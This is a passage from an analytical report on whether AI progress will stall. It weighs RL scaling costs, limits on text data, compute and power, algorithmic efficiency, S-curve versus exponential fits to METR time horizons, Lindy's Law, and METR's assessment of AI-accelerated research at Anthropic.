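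This predictable ceiling is specific to one model, recipe and set of problems, so it is not the general plateau that pessimists hope for. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Any score capped at 100% must level off eventually, and developers can then move on to harder problems.

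It is also hard to tell a ceiling from a slow rise. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve typically flattens only far beyond the compute used in most RL training. Over the measured range, a logarithmic curve with no ceiling fits about as well as one with a ceiling. Extrapolation was highly reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and mainly in mathematics.

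The cost of scaling reinforcement learning (RL) may stop developers before any ceiling does. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, raising RL compute by a factor of 100 took the score on a difficult mathematics exam from about 33% to 66%. Raising the compute used to answer by the same factor took it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in answering compute. By a rough conversion between kinds of compute, matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much RL compute.

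Scaling up RL added little to total costs at first because developers had spent so little on it. Khatri and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with RL compute equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025.

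Cheap gains from RL have therefore probably begun to run out already, which slows progress. It is unclear by how much, because OpenAI's charts cover only one exam and early models, and a better training recipe can change how much performance a given amount of compute yields, as the work on arithmetic precision showed. Longer answers have a different drawback, which is that someone has to pay for the extra compute every time they use the model. That may keep a capability away from ordinary customers, but it should give a pessimist little comfort, since a government or a large company could still afford to run one dangerous project.

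Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. Naam argues that this mostly speeds up work and helps much less with problems that a single copy could not solve. He finds logarithmic or weaker gains on harder problems in the best evidence from larger teams, though he wishes there were more evidence.

### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the supply of public text and compared it with demand. They multiplied the estimated number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page. In the revised version, the estimated stock for 2024 is about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

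Only 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the good text more than once, which the researchers count as increasing the supply by up to five times. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

Demand starts from training sets of 10–15 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows about 2.4-fold a year. On this projection, the largest training sets match the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size, which makes the models cheaper to run, the date comes about a year earlier. Using messages and posts from closed platforms would delay it by about a year and a half, but they are private, scattered among rival companies and often of poor quality.

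The forecast window has now opened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that there are only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and finds that training sets are approaching that limit. This is a fortieth of the earlier estimate, mainly because the two differ in how good text has to be to count. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a factor of 40 moves the date they reach the limit by about four years, so the definition of "high-quality" matters as much as anything in the forecast. Developers of some of the largest models keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't check how close they are to the limit.

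Images and video provide more training data, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the existing stock of both was too small to prevent a bottleneck. The safety report gives a figure for video up to about seven times as large, but still describes quality and relevance as the main difficulty.

If developers ran out of text, the data term of the formula would stay roughly constant while they continued to reduce the size term, so models would not get worse and some progress would continue. Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers would probably get around the problem. They also reported a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would cause scaling to stagnate. His company depended on scaling, and he made the estimate before RL became a main source of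 gains.

### Getting by with less fresh text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text for several full passes, called epochs. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026) refined this result in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by estimating how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement as each repeated run, using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five epochs when the run had up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it had 300.

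With a fixed supply of text, more compute eventually made their models worse. For a supply of half a billion tokens, the fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. A larger model or more epochs would have raised the loss, because the model would have started to memorise its training text and become worse at predicting other text. If nothing else could change, a data shortage would therefore halt pre-training.

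But developers can change the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to use unlimited compute with only 200 million tokens. Standard methods reached the same limit. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, larger models had lower losses throughout the range they tested. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). A combination of these changes reached a loss that the standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match. A single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept much of the benefit.

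If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a factor of 5.17 delays the shortage by a little under two years. The standard recipe in this comparison already repeated its text, so this gain is in addition to the gain from repetition. Kim and colleagues predict that it will persist with more data, but the experiment used about two million times less text than the web holds, which is a very small base for that prediction. The gain is also limited, because ensembling can't reduce the loss below a floor set by the data. The part of the loss that ensembling can still remove shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of models, so each doubling of the ensemble removes about half of what remains. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found the same pattern.

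Models can also write training text. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, which over a year comes to about three times as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3. The danger is model collapse. When researchers train each new model on the previous one's output, rare words and ideas drop out and the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites this result as evidence that naive training on self-generated text leads to a plateau or decline.

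The qualification "naive" matters because Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing human text with generated text reduces the problem, as does more varied data. Kim and colleagues even lowered the loss by training a model on the output of another model with the same design. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a more deliberate approach, which trains a generator to turn human-written sources into new text that is faithful and informative.

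Generated data works best where a computer can check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and developers now train models on millions of model-generated reasoning steps after checking each one. Developers can therefore use compute to produce training data in mathematics and programming, so a shortage of human text matters much less there than in subjects such as strategy, persuasion or management, where nobody can quickly check an answer. A data limit that takes effect around 2028 would probably slow progress unevenly, and programming, the skill that contributes most to building the next AI system, would be among the last affected.

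### Money, chips and electricity

The largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3–5 million. By 2025 the cost had risen roughly 300-fold. Another rise of that size would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030. Some forecasters argue that technology companies could not pay for this unless AI had transformed the economy by then and was funding its own expansion. Otherwise, they argue, growth in compute will taper off.

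The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that spending will stop rising at the old rate unless AI earns enormous sums. That exception matters to a pessimist, because AI systems that earn enough to pay for half-trillion-dollar training runs may already be close to the dangerous level.

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations is technically feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Well beyond that, AI training would require more than 40% of US electricity and more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could realistically produce. Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run out at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a quarter as many, and growth at the recent rate would close that gap in about a year. So text, money, chips and power could all become scarce within a few years of each other, around the end of the decade.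 That strengthens the case for a noticeable slowdown, since developers could not easily make up for a shortage of one by buying more of another.

Shortages of power and chips develop gradually. Villalobos and colleagues note that American grids were already struggling to supply data centres and that new transmission lines take many years to plan and build. A company that wants far more electricity in 2030 has to start arranging it long before then, so observers should see this limit coming. The same lead times make a sudden halt unlikely. Plants and data centres already under construction will open even if investors lose interest, and a chip factory that stops expanding still adds chips to the world's stock each year.

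Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. They used OpenAI's projection of its own spending, under which compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. On the old trend, AI systems would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month by 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

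The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but not in training method. In both families, time horizons rose with compute roughly as a power law, though the curve levelled off somewhat at the highest compute levels. The researchers do not regard this as decisive. Their projected dates also assume that time horizons double every seven months, as they did over 2019–2025, and a faster trend would make all of the dates earlier.

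Delays were longest for the most demanding milestones, because systems reach the easier ones before growth slows. A compute slowdown starting in 2028 would therefore give several extra years if the level of capability that pessimists fear is far off, but none if AI reaches it in 2027.

### The pace if computing power stopped growing

Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more compute. As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less compute to reach the same result. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it improves about 3.5-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate equivalent to 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.3 to 6.3.

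Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Together they multiply effective compute by 15. Because these are growth rates, their contributions add as logarithms. If compute stopped growing and efficiency continued to improve as before, the remaining share of the former pace would be

log 3/(log 5 + log 3) = 1.10/2.71 ≈ 41%.

That is a slowdown and not a stall. Progress that used to take one year would take about two and a half.

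A slowdown of this size could still give people more time than a short stall. In the earlier example, dangerous systems were eight doublings away and due in four years. At 41% of the pace, they would arrive in just under ten years, a delay of almost six. A three-year stall and then a return to full speed would delay them by three. Defining a plateau as a period of hardly any improvement therefore excludes some slowdowns that would give people more time than many stalls would. During such a slowdown, however, systems would become more capable every year, unlike in a stall.

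### Whether algorithms would keep improving alone

The 41% figure assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't need growing amounts of compute, and there are two reasons to doubt this.

Some discoveries are worth more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much compute is saved at each budget by switching from the training recipe of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues. With ten times the compute, the older recipe called for 1.8 times the text and the newer one for about 3.2 times. In the corrected loss formula, the penalty for limited data then falls by 19% under the older recipe and by 34% under the newer. The gap widens with every further tenfold increase. A developer would therefore gain more from this discovery each year if its compute kept growing, but only a fixed amount if its compute never grew. Some apparent algorithmic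 progress is thus a result of scaling and would end when scaling did.

Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and new ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. In the long run, growth in compute therefore limits growth in efficiency. The table shows how much this changes the result, again starting from fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency.

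| Yearly growth in compute after the limit binds | Pace if algorithms improve independently | Long-run pace if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (no limit) | 100% | 100% |
| 2× | 66% | 43% |
| 1.4× | 53% | 21% |
| None | 41% | Falls towards zero |

The last row of the right-hand column comes close to a real stall. To see how quickly it would develop, suppose that a constant supply of compute for experiments adds the same absolute amount to efficiency each year. Efficiency would be 2.1 times its starting level after one year and 6.5 times after five, compared with 243 times after five years on the old trend. Those five years would produce roughly as much progress as 20 months did before.

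That result requires compute to stop growing completely, which is much less likely than slower growth. Even if spending stayed flat, developers could buy more compute each year as chips became cheaper. The middle rows are better guides to the 2030s, and the slowdowns they describe differ greatly in severity.

The model may also overstate how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. They also thought that AI systems would take over a substantial part of AI research once their time horizons reached tens of hours. If a shortage of research labour limits algorithmic progress, a large supply of artificial researchers could speed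 it up even if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude this possibility by assumption.

Some early evidence supports them. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If a power law connected the two, its exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as much AI work. The figures don't show whether experiments were held back by compute, human attention or the quality of the AI's ideas. A compute shortage would last as long as compute stayed limited, but better models could remove the other two obstacles, and progress might then stay above 41% of its former pace even with flat compute.

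## Trend measurements and forecasts: whether progress is slowing

Shortages of computing power, text and money may slow AI progress around the end of the decade. Progress could also slow sooner, for reasons nobody has identified, and the first sign would then come from measurements of what AI systems can do. By November 2026 the published measurements showed no stall, but they differed on how fast progress was. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, found that the AI developer Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Naam found much slower progress in everyday research work at OpenAI.

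### How a bend would appear in the data

People who look for a stall often fit two curves to the same scores. An exponential grows by the same factor in every period. An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) starts out almost identically and then flattens towards a ceiling:

*h*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *h* is the measured capability, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the early growth rate. The inflection point, *t*₀, is the moment when the curve stops getting steeper. At that moment *h* equals *K*/2, so the capability can at most double after that.

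Suppose a capability follows an S-curve that at first looks like an exponential doubling every four months. The S-curve is 1.5% below the exponential two years before the inflection point, 11% below it one year before, and 50% below it at the inflection point. A year later, it is at a ninth of the exponential's level. Measurements of AI capability are rarely accurate to within 11%, so both curves fit the data well until the inflection point is very close or already past.

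The early data also provide almost no information about the height of the ceiling. Long before the bend, the formula reduces to *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), and a ceiling eight times as high with an inflection point one year later gives the same values.

### A predicted plateau and the models that passed it

METR's researchers fitted an exponential to their time horizons and found that the horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. They also fitted an S-curve and reported that its inflection point was far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

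Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps explain the difference. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 20% error is 30 minutes on a 150-minute horizon, but less than one minute on GPT-4's four-minute horizon. After squaring, the larger error counts about 1,400 times as much, so the newest few models determined most of the curve.

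That curve implied a low ceiling, probably below six hours. The ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the fitted inflection point.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies the S-curves of two technologies. One is the base model, which comes mainly from pre-training, and the other is step-by-step reasoning. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore look like one long exponential, because a new one takes off as the old one flattens. In a simplified version with any number of technologies, they prove that the product levels off after the last inflection point, by which time it has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling.

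In the fitted model, the base technology passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. But this plateau follows from the assumption that there are only two technologies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come. The evidence for reasoning's inflection date is also weak, because the newest AI model in the data came out more than six months before that date, when an S-curve and an exponential still look alike.

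The next model released after the analysis landed well above the predicted curve, as Scott Alexander describes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, at least twice the ceiling of the simple S-curve. The uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so this estimate alone does not prove the curve wrong. But according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Claude Mythos Preview later reached four hours at the stricter standard of 80% success, and its horizon at 50% must be longer.

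The simple S-curve had the lowest error on the data used to fit it, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 204 for the two-technology model, but it was the first to fail. Ge and colleagues had warned that these comparisons were unfair and that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, rather than to make a reliable forecast. AI models from early 2026 hardly test their two-technology forecast, because it also predicted rapid growth until July.

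### Whether time horizons measure progress evenly

The argument about curves assumes that each doubling of the time horizon represents a similar amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. They instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They also allowed for tasks from the same family tending to be unusually easy or hard together, and checked how well their models predicted results they had held back from fitting.

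Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost in a straight line outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This weakens the case for a slowdown. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so most of that tenfold gain came in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The later rise to several hours came in the range where each doubling requires a larger improvement. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, METR's chart understates how much faster systems have improved since 2024. They do not draw that conclusion themselves, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

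Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and involve no other agents, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement of how long people took on 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Such flaws make it risky to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of someone's job. They matter less for detecting a stall, because an error of the same proportion in every measurement shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

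Errors that grow over time are more serious. METR has few very long tasks, so its estimates become less certain as models improve. In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's public chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, two months before the plateau predicted by Ge and colleagues' two-technology model, so it cannot be used to test that prediction.

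### How long a trend of unknown cause should last

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that this does not tell us when. He cites United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off, and similar forecasts about the growth of solar power. Both sets of forecasts were repeatedly wrong for years. He chose these examples because they failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. He also mentions airspeed records, which did stop rising.

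He recommends Lindy's Law for trends whose causes are completely unknown. Under this rule, a trend can be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He estimates a 22% chance that AI's rapid improvement will end within two years.

The figure comes from one assumption. Let *L* be the total length of a trend and *a* its age when somebody observes it. If the observation comes at a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction already past, *u* = *a*/*L*, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least *t* more years if *L* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that *u* is at most *a*/(*a* + *t*). Since all values of *u* are equally likely,

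P(at least *t* more years) = *a*/(*a* + *t*).

If a trend has lasted seven years, the chance that it lasts at least two more is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it lasts at least seven more is one half, so seven years is the median remaining time. The average is infinite under this formula, not seven years as the usual statement of the law suggests, because very long continuations keep a small but significant probability.

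Whether progress is slowing depends heavily on the trend in question. Alexander counts from 2019, a common date for the start of the scaling era, but other start dates are also reasonable.

| Trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training resources since 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 24% |
| Scaling of language models since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
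| Reasoning models since late 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |

Someone who thinks reasoning training is driving progress will therefore get a figure more than four times as high as someone who counts from 2010, and the rule provides no way to tell which figure is right.

The assumption that people are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People ask when a trend will end because it has become spectacular or started to look shaky, and few would have asked about AI scaling in its first year. The rule also leaves out what people know about AI. If the cost of the largest training runs kept rising at its recent rate for seven more years, it would reach several trillion dollars. It is therefore hard to believe that spending will grow for as long as the median forecast implies, though better algorithms could keep capabilities growing without that growth. Alexander recommends the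 rule only to people who treat AI as a black box, and says that anyone who claims to understand the causes should produce a model.

Even if the 22% is right, it covers more than stalls, because Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape", which includes acceleration as well as slowing. In the earlier example, where dangerous systems are four years away, the rule gives a 4/11 (36%) chance that the trend since 2019 ends before then. For the chance of a ten-year stall that begins in time to be 15%, the value of *p* in the worked example, about two in five of those endings would have to be stalls of that length. Many could instead be accelerations, slowdowns or short pauses.

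### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI progress may already be accelerating. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's researchers studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and the use of AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

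The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

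Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other developers. For a pessimist hoping that the whole field will stall, 1.4 is more relevant than 1.9. Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders, as Naam points out, and catching up does not advance the frontier. Even the lowest estimate, 1.1, means that Anthropic's progress sped up slightly rather than slowed.

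The central estimate may be too high. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's estimate also exceeds the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models. Those models are valuable evidence because an outsider who looks only at public releases might miss a speedup or a slowdown.

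METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. If so, Anthropic's pace without AI help would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two accounts are partly compatible, because developers can spend more on staff, experiments and running their models as well as on training compute, but they differ on how much AI contributed.

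Employees gave far higher figures than those in either account. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered them quickly, and a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

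METR's researchers saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But their understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detailed information, and they were not confident in the conclusion. It also doesn't cover limits that take effect later, such as in 2028.

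Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. There was also some disagreement within METR's team, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

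The assessment counts against the plateau that Ge and colleagues' two-technology model forecast after July 2026, because Anthropic completed training runs for new models between July and October and its scores kept rising. However, the assessment uses a different measure from the model's and covers only one company.

Faster progress also leaves less time for a stall to begin before dangerous systems arrive. If those systems are a fixed amount of progress away, doubling the pace means they arrive in two years instead of four. Under Alexander's rule, the chance that the trend since 2019 ends before they arrive then drops from 36% to 22%. For the chance of a ten-year stall to be 15%, two in three of those endings would have to be stalls of that length.

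Mowshowitz, who thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone, found the report grim but not surprising. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates may be wrong or that progress may hit a bottleneck. In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

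### Slower progress on everyday work

Naam thinks benchmarks are misleading about how close AI is getting to doing research by itself, and how fast. In September 2026, OpenAI published its models' success rates on real tasks inside the company, broken down by task length, and it updated them in November. Google published similar data for a single period. From these, Naam estimates that models complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures in the models' tools.

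He compares these figures with METR-style horizons projected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The projected horizons are roughly six to nine hours, which is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. METR had acknowledged that its task lengths might be up to ten times what an expert in the field would need, but that explains only part of the gap.

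Real-task horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons by a factor of 33, or about five doublings. If they also doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark level only 20 months later. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than implied by either METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of very rapid progress. If this continues, the delay will be much longer than 20 months and will keep growing.

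The data cover only four months at one company, and the tasks may have changed during that time. As models improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, or tasks they used to do themselves. The success rate could then stay flat even as the models became more useful. METR's tasks are artificial, but their difficulty does not change as models improve.

METR and Naam can both be right, because METR estimated how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam looked at untidy work in which the goal may be unclear and the tools may fail. If a dangerous system would need to handle that kind of work over long periods, his figures imply that a pessimist has more time than METR's do, but they offer little evidence that progress will stall. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's self-improvement would have to be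 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology.

Revenue is another indication of practical value. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Such growth would be unlikely if the technology's usefulness had stopped increasing, and it makes a funding shortage less likely in the near term.

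The combined revenue of AI companies can grow at an increasing rate even if no company's own growth is speeding up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company with 80% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another with 20% grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, because the faster company has become a larger part of the total. Combined measures of AI capability can appear to accelerate for the same reason when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one.

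### Forecasts and how they have fared

Few forecasts address a stall directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown or plateau, growth at the current rate, and dramatic acceleration as all plausible through 2030. This fairly describes the uncertainty, but it doesn't give a pessimist a number to use for *p*.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its estimates for 2026, predicts more specifically that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (RL) takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. It finds that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The prediction fits the rising cost of RL. Growth might fall back to the threefold rate, at which horizons would still double every seven or eight months.

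Forecasts of both faster and slower progress have missed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, from August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt looked back on arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought eight-hour horizons by August. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of around 135 days rather than 210 and no very large jumps. Greenblatt later expected AI to speed up research only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's estimate of the resulting acceleration was much higher.

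Commentators have judged *AI 2027* both too fast and too slow. Naam says it overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Mowshowitz says METR's finding on the acceleration of research puts events several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam is judging the scenario by the tasks AI can complete and Mowshowitz by the pace of AI development, and its conclusion holds only if it is right about both.

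Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may do the same. That record is a reason to be cautious about predicting an imminent stall, but it cannot rule one out. Forecasters who raise their estimates after each surprise will overestimate progress when it slows.

### Limits that have not yet taken effect

Even accurate measurements of steady growth provide little evidence about whether that growth will later hit a ceiling. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engines, and engineers who understood those engines could see the limit approaching more clearly than anyone fitting a curve to the records. If AI has a similar limit, evidence for it would have to come from understanding how the systems work and what they need.

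Recognising a stall would also take time. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.5 times the central estimate. If time horizons had been doubling every four months and then stopped growing, it would take about ten months for a measurement this uncertain to fall clearly below the old trend. Measuring several models together would shorten the wait, but using a test suite with too few long tasks would lengthen it.

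Outsiders face a further delay because developers keep their best models private for months. A developer could appear to have stalled because it was holding back releases while its internal models improved, or it could keep releasing models it had finished earlier after its research had stalled. METR avoided this problem by examining internal data, but the public cannot see its analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part that would give the earliest warning of a plateau.

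## Arguments about architecture: whether language models stop short

Some sceptics argue from how language models work, because a limit on what the models can do might not show up in test scores until late. They think a network trained mainly to predict text lacks something a dangerous system would need, and that more computing power won't supply it. If they are right, progress towards dangerous AI will stop until somebody finds a different method. The value of the delay then depends on how long that takes and how fast the new method improves.

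### Abilities that language models may lack

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander writes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Neither had changed his position by September. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes LeCun calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Marcus disputed that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

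Nobody can refute a claim about which kind of system will reach human level first until one does. Marcus's claim that larger language models will never be able to plan is easier to test, and it looks weak. METR estimated a task length of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and few people could finish a task that long without planning. Marcus could answer that his claim was about making models larger, and that much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

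*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six abilities on which language models have supposedly made no progress: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. This is wrong for reliability, at least, since Claude Mythos Preview can complete four-hour tasks with 80% success, while GPT-4 managed only four-minute tasks with 50% success. Data efficiency is a better example, because leading models still train on trillions of words, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that.

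Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, bases his argument mainly on continual learning. A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. It can still use the text it is given, but it doesn't learn a trade over months of practice as a person does. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that imitating people cannot produce this ability. To imitate someone who has studied a new subject for six months, a model would have to work out what they had learned, and the only practical way to do that is to run a learning process. Developers could add a program that repeatedly collects new data and retrains the model, but he says the learning would then come from that program, not from imitation.

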